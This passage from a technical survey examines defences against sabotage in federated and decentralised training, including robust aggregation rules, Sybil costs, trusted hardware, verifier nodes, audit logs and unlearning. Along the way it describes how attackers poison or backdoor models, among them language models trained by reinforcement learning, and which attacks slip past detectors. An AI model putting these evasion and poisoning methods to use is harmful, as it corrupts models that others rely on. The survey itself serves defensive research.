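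Pluralis-8B's training loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained comparison model and finished at 2.41. The 40-day run attracted far more volunteers than it could use. Payments may matter more in a longer run or a more expensive one, such as Covenant-72B, which needed eight data-centre processors from each participant.

### Would these runs have met a saboteur?

The success of these runs shows that the systems could cope with the people who took part. Knowing how likely those people were to include a determined saboteur helps in judging how the systems would cope with one.

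If, as before, one participant in a thousand is an attacker indifferent to payment, the chance that at least one was among 70 participants in Covenant-72B is 6.8%. For the 176 operators of Pluralis-8B, it is 16%. Both runs would therefore probably have succeeded even if their defences against sabotage had been useless.

These experimental models were not obvious targets for saboteurs. A state agency has little to gain from damaging a model that is no better than one Meta released three years earlier. A system's record on such models is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare when training a fraud detector that banks rely on.

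A saboteur may also have taken part without anyone noticing. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another system on Bittensor that splits a model among its participants. It pays a fixed amount for each unit of training work, and validators check participants by repeating part of their work without warning. To find participants who harm the model, the paper also proposes sending examples along random paths through the network and flagging participants whose paths tend to end in a high loss.

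They demonstrated this only in a simple simulation, with five layers of five participants each, and left it out of the first release. The loss averaged 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A malicious participant raised it by 10%, or 0.45, which is easy to see because it is more than twice the standard deviation. If the attack raised the loss by only 0.1%, the system would need about 10,000 times as many examples to detect it with the same confidence.

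*SENTINEL* (2026), which uses verifier nodes to look for suspicious signals between the stages of a model, reports a similar pattern. In its experiments, the method caught strong attacks more often, while weak ones could go undetected. The paper points out that the method catches the attacks that would disrupt training most. This helps against an attacker who wants training to fail, but less against one planting a backdoor, who has every reason to keep training running smoothly.

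## Aggregation rules that limit any client's influence

Robust aggregation limits a minority's influence on the result without having to identify the harmful updates, as a filter must. Its guarantees hold if at most f of the n clients in a round are hostile, whatever those clients want. They therefore don't depend on the money weight w, and they cover an attacker who is indifferent to payment as well as a broken phone.

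Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 for a single parameter. The first four are honest and average 1.0, but the mean of all five is 20.8. The median, which is the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, which gives 1.03. If the fifth client sent a million instead, the mean would rise above 200,000, while the median and the trimmed mean would stay the same.

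### How the rules work

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so the combined update may not match any client's update. To guard against f attackers, the trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates. In the version that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues analyse in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), the server finds each update's n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, and adds up the squared distances to them. It keeps the update with the lowest total. In the example, the total is 0.02 for each update of 1.0, 0.06 for 0.9 and 1.1, and about 29,000 for 100, so Krum returns 1.0 and discards every other honest client's update for that round.

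Clipping keeps all the updates but shortens the long ones. In its simplest form, norm-bounding, the server sets a maximum length. With a maximum of 2, the update of 100 shrinks to 2 and the average is 1.2. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, instead limits each update's distance from a starting point, usually the previous round's result:

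$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\Big).$$

Here v is the starting point, xᵢ is client i's update and τ is the maximum distance from v. If v = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the honest clients' differences from v are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the server cuts the fifth client's from 99.2 to 0.5. The average difference is 0.26, so the result is 1.06. Whatever the fifth client sends, the result stays between 0.86 and 1.06.

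Nearest-neighbour mixing prepares the updates for one of the other rules. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, again counting the update itself. The four honest updates all become 1.0 and the hostile one becomes 25.8. The plain average of these five values would still be 6.0, so the server must follow the mixing with a median or another robust rule.

Mixing is more useful when honest clients disagree. Suppose all nine clients in a round are honest, and five send 1 while four send −1. Their average is 0.11, but the median and Krum both return 1. If the server allows for two attackers, mixing turns each 1 into 0.43 and each −1 into −0.14. The median is then 0.43, which is much closer to the true average.

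### A definition of robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues call a rule (f, κ)-robust if the following holds for any n updates and for every group S containing n − f of them:

$$\|R - m_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\,V_S .$$

Here R is the rule's result, m_S is the average of the group's updates and V_S is their variance (their mean squared distance from that average). A smaller robustness coefficient κ gives a better guarantee. The condition has to hold for every group of that size because the server cannot identify the honest one.

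No rule can meet this condition once half the clients are hostile. Suppose five of ten clients send 0 and the other five send 1. If the first five are honest, their variance is zero, so the result must be exactly 0; by the same reasoning, it must be exactly 1 if the other five are honest. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot give both answers.

Even a smaller hostile group leaves some error. Suppose eight clients send 0, two send 1, and the server knows that two of the ten are hostile. The eight might be the honest ones, so the result must be 0. But if the attackers are two of the clients that sent 0, the honest average is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The squared error of 0.0625 is a third of that variance, so κ cannot be below 1/3. The same argument gives a general minimum of f/(n − 2f) for κ.

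The table compares this minimum with the coefficients that *Fixing by Mixing* proves for three rules:

| Hostile clients | Lowest possible κ | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.35 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

Taking square roots turns these into distances. With 20% hostile clients, even an ideal rule can miss the honest average by 0.58 times the typical spread of honest updates, and with 40%, by 1.4 times.

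These figures are for the worst possible arrangement of updates, and ordinary cases are milder. If there are many clients and the honest values for one parameter follow a normal distribution, attackers can shift the median by at most 0.07 standard deviations when they are 5% of clients, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%.

Some of the proven limits are also very loose. Mixing before the median lowers the proven coefficient from 4.5 to 2.3 when 5% of clients are hostile, but raises it from 7.1 to 16 when 20% are. In tests with 24% hostile clients, however, mixing helped considerably. The guarantee for centred clipping covers at most 10% hostile clients, and with 5% it allows a squared error of 200 times the average squared distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and the rule performed far better in their experiments than the guarantee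 requires.

### A lower ceiling when data differ

If all the honest clients draw on the same kind of data, their updates differ only through sampling noise, which larger samples reduce. Updates from hospitals with different kinds of patients will still differ, however much data each hospital uses. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that because the server cannot distinguish these differences from an attack, some error remains no matter how long training lasts. This error is proportional to the share of clients that are hostile and to the variance between honest clients' gradients.

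Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the disagreement with two numbers, G and B. If Lᵢ is client i's loss, H is the set of honest clients and L_H is their average loss, then at every θ

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

G limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. B limits how much the disagreement grows away from that point. The researchers prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless the hostile share is below

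$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

The ceiling is a half if B = 0, a third if B = 1 and a quarter if B² = 2. The proof uses two equally large groups of clients with steep losses whose minima are far apart. One of these groups is hostile, but the server cannot tell which, and the remaining clients don't help because their losses are nearly flat. A higher B allows the two minima to be further apart.

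Below the ceiling, some error remains. For losses with a curvature of at least μ, no algorithm can guarantee that the honest clients' average loss will end up closer to its minimum than

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{h}{1-(2+B^2)h}, \qquad h = \frac{f}{n} .$$

Here h is the share of clients that are hostile. If B² = 2, the second fraction is 0.06 when 5% of clients are hostile and 1 when 20% are, so four times as many attackers cause 16 times the unavoidable error. A hostile share of 40% is above the ceiling, so the error has no limit.

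An experiment on handwritten digits gave a similar limit on the share of attackers. Each of ten honest clients held examples of only one digit, and between one and nine attackers reversed their gradients. The researchers combined mixing with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. All four combinations failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients (three attackers are 23% of the total, and four are 29%).

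The exception is when a single model can fit every honest client's data. G is then zero, and so is the unavoidable error, provided the hostile share is below the ceiling. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that modern neural networks usually have enough parameters for this. But two banks that label the same kind of transaction differently would still disagree, however large the model.

### Discarding rare data along with the attack

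Some robust rules harm the model even when nobody attacks. Suppose three clients each have data that affect a different parameter, and they send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average moves every parameter by a third, but the median of each parameter is 0, so the model learns nothing from any of the clients.

*Learning from History* trained a digit classifier with 16 honest clients on data in which each class was half as common as the one before. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy because the models learned only the two most common of the ten classes, which made up about 75% of the examples. In a similar test with 20 honest clients, each with different data, plain averaging and centred clipping both scored 98.8%, compared with 89.9% for Krum and 80.4% for the median.

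Attackers can exploit this weakness without sending anything abnormal. In the bucketing paper, five of 25 clients copied one honest client's updates, which made that client's data seem more typical than they were. Plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy and centred clipping 91.5%, but the median fell to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%. The same weakness may explain why Krum scored ten points below plain averaging in one of the tests by Commey and colleagues, who also divided the data unevenly.

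Bucketing is meant to fix this by placing clients in small random groups and averaging each group's updates before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, accuracy under the copying attack rose to 78.6% for the median and 53.2% for Krum. But one attacker contaminates a whole group, so five attackers among 25 clients can affect five of the 13 groups.

Nearest-neighbour mixing does not depend on chance in this way. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them hostile, and very uneven data. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks:

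| Rule | Alone | With random groups | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy, and training without attackers reached 98.0%. Mixing was clearly the best option, but even the trimmed mean with mixing lost 19 points. The figures also somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because each is the highest reached at any point in training and a real server might not know when to stop.

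### Small deviations and backdoors

Updates that do gross damage are the easiest to limit because they lie far from the honest ones. An update with a small deviation can be closer to the honest average than most honest updates. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates differ from their average by about 1 in each, which puts an honest update about 1,000 away from the average. A hostile update that differs by 0.3 in every parameter is only 300 away, so a rule based on distance may well select it. These small deviations can add up when colluding attackers all push the same way, whereas honest differences partly cancel because they point in many directions.

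Such deviations can also build up from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a rule that doesn't use individual clients' earlier updates cannot remove this error, even if all clients have the same kind of data. Their remedy is momentum, where each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging over about 100 rounds shrinks random noise to roughly a tenth of its size but leaves a constant push of 0.3 unchanged, which makes the push easier to detect.

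Momentum requires the same clients to take part repeatedly. That suits a consortium of banks, but a phone that trains once a month has no useful running average. The guarantee also assumes that the same clients are hostile throughout. If the hostile clients could change every round, no algorithm could remove the error.

A backdoor is harder to exclude because the guarantees limit the size of the error in an update but not the update's effect on particular inputs. If a fraud detector wrongly approves one kind of payment that makes up 0.01% of transactions, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. An honest bank that has seen a rare type of fraud will also send an update that mainly affects a few unusual transactions, so stricter exclusion could remove data that the other banks need. Both papers by Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors as an open problem.

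Clipping makes one kind of backdoor attack harder by limiting the length of each client's update. In the one-round attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker enlarges a hostile update enough to outweigh everyone else's. Clipping prevents this, so the attacker has to spread the attack over more rounds or control more clients.

### From realistic attackers to 45% hostile clients

For a time, the evidence suggested that simple rules were enough. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) tested attacks on overall accuracy with far fewer hostile clients than earlier research had assumed. When 1% of clients were hostile, models trained with robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. Norm-bounding worked as well as more complicated methods.

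The paper also calls plain averaging highly robust, but in its own tests, accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when just 0.01% of clients manipulated their updates directly. That loss would be serious for most products. Accuracy fell only to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients corrupted their training data instead.

Some aggregation rules reduced accuracy much more than others. In a test with 1,000 honest clients and photographs divided unevenly among them, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding matched plain averaging at 86.6%, while the median scored 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Norm-bounding is therefore an attractive minimum defense for a large network of phones, although the study did not test whether it stops backdoors.

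The researchers argued that manipulated updates were unlikely to be a major risk in consortia because banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. Those precautions may not stop an intruder like Volt Typhoon.

More recent work tests larger shares of hostile clients and more careful attacks. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a common test system for 15 attacks and 17 defences because researchers had usually tested their own methods under different conditions. They write that rules such as Krum and the median handle random noise and reversed gradients well, while attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates are much harder to detect.

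Three rules from 2025 are meant to improve on a fixed median or trimmed mean. *PRODIGY*, by Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), scores each update on how close it is to other updates and on whether its nearest neighbours vary by a normal amount. It multiplies the two scores, excludes the f updates with the lowest results, where f is the number of attackers the server allows for, and weights the rest by their results. If f is three and three clients send identical updates, their neighbours show no variation, so all three score zero. The researchers tested it on photographs and handwritten characters with 10 to 100 clients, of which 10% to 30% were hostile. It remained accurate in some settings where established rules failed, and in the other settings its worst results were better than theirs. Attackers who varied their updates slightly would be harder to catch, and honest clients with nearly identical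 data might look suspicious.

The server also has to choose f, although it rarely knows how many clients are hostile. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, avoid choosing f by estimating the probability that each client is honest. Their method starts with a plain average, gives less weight to updates far from it, recalculates the average and repeats until the values settle. They tested it with 20 clients, in some cases varying the number of attackers between rounds, up to nine (45%). It performed consistently well against the attacks they tried, including a backdoor.

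The formal guarantee still requires an honest majority, and it applies to a slower procedure that finds the most tightly clustered group of n − f updates. With 20 clients (n) and eight attackers (f), this procedure must compare 125,970 groups. Its proven coefficient with 40% hostile clients is 12, compared with 18 for Krum (lower is better), but the faster method only approximates this search.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server learns each client's weight during training. The server caps the weights, sets some to zero and favours clients whose gradients help reduce the weighted loss. In one test on handwritten digits with 40% of clients hostile, the attackers' weights stayed close to zero while the honest clients' weights settled at higher values. Each step requires two exchanges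 with every client, though the researchers found that faster learning could make up for this. A high reported loss lowers a client's weight, so an honest hospital with difficult cases might lose influence.

### Hostile majorities and damage within the limit

These guarantees apply to the clients in each round, so an honest majority overall may not be enough. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are hostile and the server picks ten at random each round. The chance that at least half of those ten are hostile is 2.5% in any one round, but 92% for at least one round in 100. Larger random groups make this much less likely, and payments might reduce the hostile share by keeping self-interested clients honest. An attacker who can register many fake (Sybil) identities could still gain a majority without recruiting anyone.

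Even when there are no more attackers than assumed, the permitted error may be serious for some clients. Suppose eight of ten hospitals are honest, with B = 0, G² = 1 and μ = 1. No algorithm can then guarantee that the honest hospitals' average loss will be less than 0.042 above its minimum. That increase could be spread evenly, or one hospital's loss could rise by 0.33 while the other seven hospitals' losses stay the same.

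## Controlling entry, checking work and undoing damage

Besides using robust aggregation, a server's operator can restrict who may send updates and check how clients produced them. If an attack succeeds anyway, the operator can try to repair the model.

### One account for each participant

Robust aggregation fails if an attacker opens enough fake (Sybil) accounts. In a project with ten honest hospitals, ten fake accounts would make up half the clients.

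Vetted membership is the simplest defence. A consortium of banks can admit only firms it has checked and give each firm one account, so an attacker who wants a second account has to take over a second bank. This keeps out strangers regardless of their money weight, but it does not stop a member who turns dishonest or an intruder who takes over a member's machine.

Larger projects can settle for verifying that each account belongs to a different person or company. But attaching a name to every update would weaken privacy. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests using group signatures to avoid this. A client signs anonymously as a member of the group, but if it signs twice in the same context, such as one training round, the server can tell that both signatures came from the same member. Someone still has to make sure nobody joins the group twice.

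### What a share of the clients costs

Open systems have no gatekeeper, so they need another way to limit accounts. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) studies this problem in blockchains, where strangers jointly maintain a record. Because accounts cost nothing to create, these systems generally measure a participant's size by something scarce, such as computing power or deposited money. The possible attackers considered in the paper include an unfriendly nation-state.

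Suppose a federated learning system accepts one update for each fixed amount of stake. If honest clients deposit H in total and an attacker deposits X, the attacker's share is s = X/(H + X). Solving for X gives the budget the attacker needs:

$$X = \frac{sH}{1-s} .$$

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, uses the same relationship in another form: an attacker with A times the honest participants' resources has a share of A/(A + 1). For 1,000 honest clients that deposit €500 each, H is €500,000, and the formula gives these amounts:

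| Attacker's share | Attacker's deposit | Honest deposits per €1 of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €55,600 | €9 |
| 20% | €125,000 | €4 |
| One third | €250,000 | €2 |
| 50% | €500,000 | €1 |

These amounts matter only if the server uses robust aggregation. With plain averaging, a single €500 account can be enough to ruin the model.

The money weight w does not appear in the formula, so the limit applies even to attackers who do not care about money. Activists with €10,000 could open only 20 accounts, or 2% of the total.

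A state agency could easily afford €125,000. The hypothetical agency described earlier valued the failure of a shared fraud detector at €50 million. To make a 20% share cost that much, the honest clients would have to deposit €200 million in total, or €200,000 each. Few hospitals could afford that deposit, and no phone owner would agree to make it.

### Entry prices and deterrence

A deposit also costs an attacker only the lost interest unless the server confiscates it. At 5% a year, tying up €125,000 for a ten-day training run costs about €171. The attacker may also earn payments while behaving well. Budish proves that, under ideal conditions, such rewards cover the entire cost of attacking a blockchain.

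Budish compares a blockchain to a bank protected only by guards at the door. The bank has to pay for enough guards at all times to stop a robber who has to overcome them only once. An ordinary bank also relies on police and courts, which can protect many banks at once because the threat of prison deters most people. In Budish's main example, protecting a blockchain like Bitcoin against an attack worth $1 billion costs about $2.6 trillion a year. If the attacker also lost the value of its specialised equipment, protection would be roughly 2,500 times cheaper.

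The dollar figures depend on how Bitcoin works, but the contrast also applies to federated learning. Deterrence costs little because an effective punishment rarely has to be carried out, but it only works on clients that fear the punishment. An entry price also limits attackers who don't fear it to what they can afford, but honest clients pay much of the cost.

If the server confiscated deposits, an attacker would lose the whole deposit instead of only the interest on it, but confiscation requires evidence. On some blockchains, a participant who approves two conflicting records leaves cryptographic proof. Budish and colleagues show that a system can then punish the attacker without harming honest participants, as long as the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake, honest stakeholders stay active and messages arrive within a known time. A poisoned update is not comparable proof,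 because an honest client with unusual data might have sent it. The server would also have to keep every deposit until it discovered the attack, which could take months for a backdoor.

### Paying with computation

A system can require computing time from clients instead of money. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) proposes SyDeLP, which requires every account to solve a puzzle before its update counts. Each step of the puzzle needs the previous step's result, so extra processors cannot speed up a single puzzle. However, an attacker can use extra processors to solve several puzzles at once and so run more accounts.

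The puzzle becomes easier for an account each time the system accepts its update and harder each time it rejects one. With D as the initial difficulty, T as the number of rounds and Φ as the account's score, the difficulty is

$$D\left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi} .$$

The designer chooses α, which is at least 1. With T = 100 and α = 2, a client that the system has accepted 99 times in a row faces 37% of the original difficulty.

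A patient attacker can earn the same discount by sending honest updates, then use the computing time it saves to open more accounts. The formula limits this growth, so an attacker with the computing power to run P accounts at the start can never run more than αP. If the aggregation rule tolerates 40 hostile accounts and α = 2, the system is safe only if the attacker can run at most 20 at the start. SyDeLP assumes such a limit on the attacker's computing power but cannot enforce it, and a state agency could exceed it by renting a data centre.

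Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP on a spam filter for text messages, with 33 hostile clients out of 100. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the filter catches most spam and most of its warnings are right. In most cases, F1 stayed close to its attack-free level. It fell almost to zero when hostile clients trained separate models on reversed labels, an attack that also defeated the two competing defences.

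The researchers fixed the number of hostile accounts in advance and left the attack through growing discounts to future work. The results therefore test the aggregation rule, a version of Krum that averages several central updates, and provide little evidence about the puzzles.

### Hardware that protects the training program

Once clients have joined, the server's operator may want evidence that they train as instructed. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program the machine's owner cannot read or change. The processor can also sign a statement that identifies the program, which is called attestation. If all clients trained inside such an area, their owners could not simply multiply an update by 30 before sending it.

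This protection depends on attackers being unable to extract the hardware's secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extracted secrets through a device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Such attacks require physical access to the machine, so guarded data centres are safer. But in federated learning the client usually owns the machine, so the person with physical access may be the one the hardware is meant to restrain.

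*PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models, excludes physical attacks from its guarantees. Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors with software alone.

### Repeating the work or proving it

A server can also check an update by repeating the client's training, but this would require the client's private data, which defeats the purpose of federated learning. The method is better suited to open training runs on public text.

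Spot checks take less computation than repeating all the work, but they will probably miss a single false update. If a server repeats a random 5% of the work, it has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100 false updates, but only a 5% chance of catching a client that sends just one.

Checking a finished language model's answers takes far fewer resources than checking its training. A model normally writes an answer piece by piece, but a checker that already has the whole answer can process it in a single pass. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that this check takes about 1% of the resources needed to produce the answer.

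A cryptographic proof can show that a client did a calculation correctly without revealing its data. This would suit federated learning, but Wang and colleagues report that such proofs take several orders of magnitude more computation than running a language model. Proving a whole training step would therefore be impractical for large models, although clients can prove simpler facts about an update, such as its length.

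### Verifier nodes between the stages of a model

*SENTINEL* checks workers without repeating their work. Its verifier nodes monitor everything that workers on one stage of a model send to the next, and each keeps a running average of these signals. An update might combine 90% of the old average with 10% of the workers' latest average, so an old average of 2.0 and a latest average of 2.2 would give 2.02. The verifier measures how far each worker's signal is from the running average, using several kinds of distance, and flags the worker if any of them is abnormally large. A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately for an extreme deviation. Long periods of normal behaviour reduce a worker's violation count, so an honest worker can recover from occasional faults.

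In one test, hostile workers sent old signals. When verifiers compared workers only with the current average, 77% of the workers they flagged were honest. When they used the running average, they caught every attacker and flagged no honest workers.

The researchers also tested a mixture of attacks on a language model with 600 million parameters. In each stage, three of the eight workers were attackers. Across three text datasets, the verifiers caught 87% to 92% of the attackers, and 82% to 92% of the workers they flagged were attackers. F1 was between 0.87 and 0.90, and the model's loss was close to its loss without attacks. On a model with four billion parameters, F1 fell to about 0.80 because the verifiers missed nearly a third of the attackers. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without attacks.

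The verifiers caught none of the hostile workers who reversed some or all of the signs in the gradients they sent. These attacks made the model worse, raising its loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, though this was a much smaller increase than most attacks caused without verification.

Verifiers are cheaper than workers because they do not need graphics processors. The paper estimates that a verifier costs $0.154 an hour and a worker $1.212. At these prices, a network with 32 verifiers and 128 workers, the size used in one of the paper's tests, would spend about 3% as much on verifiers as on workers. Duplicating every worker's calculation would catch every attacker but halve the training speed, from 12,966 tokens a second to 6,483.

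The method has low overhead but relies on several assumptions. The verifiers and the workers that run the first and last stages must be honest, and so must all workers during the first 1,000 steps. Hostile workers must also make up less than half of each stage. The experiments ensured this by placing a fixed number of attackers in each stage. If 32 attackers among 128 workers were instead spread at random over 16 stages of eight, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one stage was half hostile or worse. The method also does not cover backdoors.

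### Correct training on false data

A client can pass every check on its computation and still poison the model. Suppose a bank changes the labels of 1,000 fraudulent payments to "legitimate" and runs the approved training program on attested hardware. A cryptographic proof would confirm that the program ran correctly, but the resulting update would still train the shared model to approve fraud. To prevent this, someone would have to check the labels against an independent source, such as customers' complaints, and such a source may not exist.

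A related problem arises when participants train on one another's answers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2026) studies decentralised reinforcement learning, in which several computers answer the same mathematics or coding problems and share their answers as text. Each model learns to produce more answers like those that earned a high reward.

The reward mainly reflects whether an answer is correct, so a hostile participant can add unwanted content to a correct answer and still earn a high reward. A scheme that paid for correct answers would pay such an attacker too. Honest participants' models then learn the unwanted content along with the solution. In the experiments, some attacks succeeded every time after as few as 50 training steps. According to the 2025 version of *Hail to the Thief*, attacks still worked when participants had no access to the correct answers.

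Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks how probable a shared answer is according to the model's own predictions, and the other uses a separate language model to judge it. The defences stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long. Those answers were essentially correct, but models trained on them would waste computing time.

### Checking updates without reading them

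Secure aggregation adds random masks to the updates that cancel out when summed, so the server can recover only the total. For example, two clients with updates of 3 and 5 might agree on a mask of 7 and send 10 and −2. The server can calculate the total of 8 but cannot recover either update. If the second client's update were 500, the server would get a total of 503 but could not identify the client responsible or calculate a median.

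*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) recommends adding zero-knowledge proofs to reconcile privacy with inspection. These proofs show that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing the value.

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, a client first sends a cryptographic commitment to each number in its update, which hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later. The client can then prove that each number lies within a permitted range and that the update has the right length. This would expose the update of 500 but not a small backdoor within the limits.

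*Armadillo* (2025) points out that some earlier designs must abandon the round once they detect a cheating client. A saboteur could then prevent training by getting caught in every round. Armadillo completes the round despite cheating clients. Its tests used updates of up to about 16,000 numbers, enough for some small phone models, and it excludes large language models.

Clients can also prove more complicated facts. *ByzSFL* (2025) adapts FLTrust, a robust aggregation method that gives an update more weight if it points in a similar direction to a trusted reference. Each client calculates its own weight and proves that the calculation is correct. The calculation is fast because the client can see its own update. The server can then combine the encrypted updates without reading them. The paper reports that FLTrust can withstand attacks even when more than 90% of clients are hostile, but this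 depends on a good reference. An honest hospital whose patients differ greatly from the reference data could lose much of its influence.

### Tracing a harmful update

If a harmful update gets through, the operator needs to know where it came from. *RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of log. In the simpler one, the server records each update with the client's identity, the time and a hash (a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the update). In the other, each client signs its update, and the server stores the signature and hash on a blockchain so that nobody can secretly rewrite the record.

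They tested both on handwritten digits with 50 clients, 20 of which took part in each of 20 rounds. With 30% hostile clients, an auditor could identify 65% of the attackers using the simple log and 95% using the blockchain. The detection rate for tampering was 58% with the simple log and 92% with the blockchain. With plain averaging, a round took about 44 milliseconds without a log, 50 with the simple log and 137 with the blockchain. The blockchain's extra 92 milliseconds would add only about 15 minutes to a run of 10,000 rounds, but Chowdhury and colleagues warn that writing to it could become a bottleneck in larger systems.

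The improvement in identifying attackers is hard to interpret. A signature shows who sent an update, but an auditor still has to judge from the update's contents whether it was harmful, and both logs let the auditor link those contents to a client.

Neither log blocks an attack, because the auditor examines the logs only after training. The method also assumes that each client has a stable identity and keeps its signing key safe. If an intruder steals a hospital's key, the log will attribute the intruder's updates to the hospital. With secure aggregation, the server also cannot log individual clients' updates, because it never sees them. It could instead keep the clients' commitments and ask the clients to reveal their updates after an incident. A hostile client might refuse, but that would give the operator a reason to exclude it.

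### Testing before release and going back

An operator can test the finished model before anyone relies on it, but ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. If a backdoor affects one input in 10,000, a random test with 10,000 examples has a 63% chance of including at least one affected input. Even then, a single mistake would hardly stand out among the model's normal errors. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, a larger test will not help.

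A gradual release gives users time to notice what the tests missed, as happened with the XZ backdoor. A bank could run a new fraud detector alongside the old one for a few weeks and investigate any payment that only one of them flags.

If the operator discovers an attack, the simplest remedy is to restore a copy of the model from before it began, which requires knowing when that was. If the attack began in round 9,000 of 10,000, this discards 10% of the training. If it began in round 500, this discards 95%, and retraining from the start without the attacker would be almost as quick.

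### Removing an attacker's influence

Unlearning methods try to remove one client's influence while keeping most of the training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, developed a method called FAUN, which starts from the damaged model:

- The server averages each known attacker's last ten updates to estimate the direction in which that attacker was pushing the model.
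- It adjusts this estimate to make it as harmful as possible on a small set of clean data, within a fixed limit.
- It subtracts the result from the model during ten rounds of training with the remaining clients, who then continue without this correction.

In the main test, six of 20 clients were hostile during 200 rounds of training on handwritten digits. The researchers compared FAUN with three earlier methods and with retraining from scratch. One attack lowered general accuracy, and the other planted a backdoor:

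| Method | Accuracy after general attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744–790 |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338–376 |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |

FAUN took less than a third as long as retraining and came within 1.5 percentage points of its accuracy. It was faster mostly because it used 50 rounds instead of 200. In this test, FedRecover and FedEraser were slower than retraining and produced less accurate models.

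Recovery was similar on harder data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, FAUN raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2% after a general attack, compared with 84.5% for retraining. On news articles, it reduced a backdoor's success rate from 44.2% to 2.7%. Retraining reduced it to 0.7%, so a small part of the backdoor may have survived FAUN.

In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) compare the latest updates from honest and hostile clients, then set to zero some of the largest model weights on which the two groups differ most. They report that this lowers accuracy on the attackers' data to about the level of a retrained model and preserves performance on honest clients' data. The method is also faster and needs less storage than earlier ones.

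Both methods start with a list of attackers, and compiling it may be the hardest part. FAUN also needs clean data and copies of individual updates, which secure aggregation would normally hide. The server doesn't know in advance which clients will be hostile, so it must store recent updates from all of them. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, ten rounds of updates from 1,000 clients take up 40 gigabytes.

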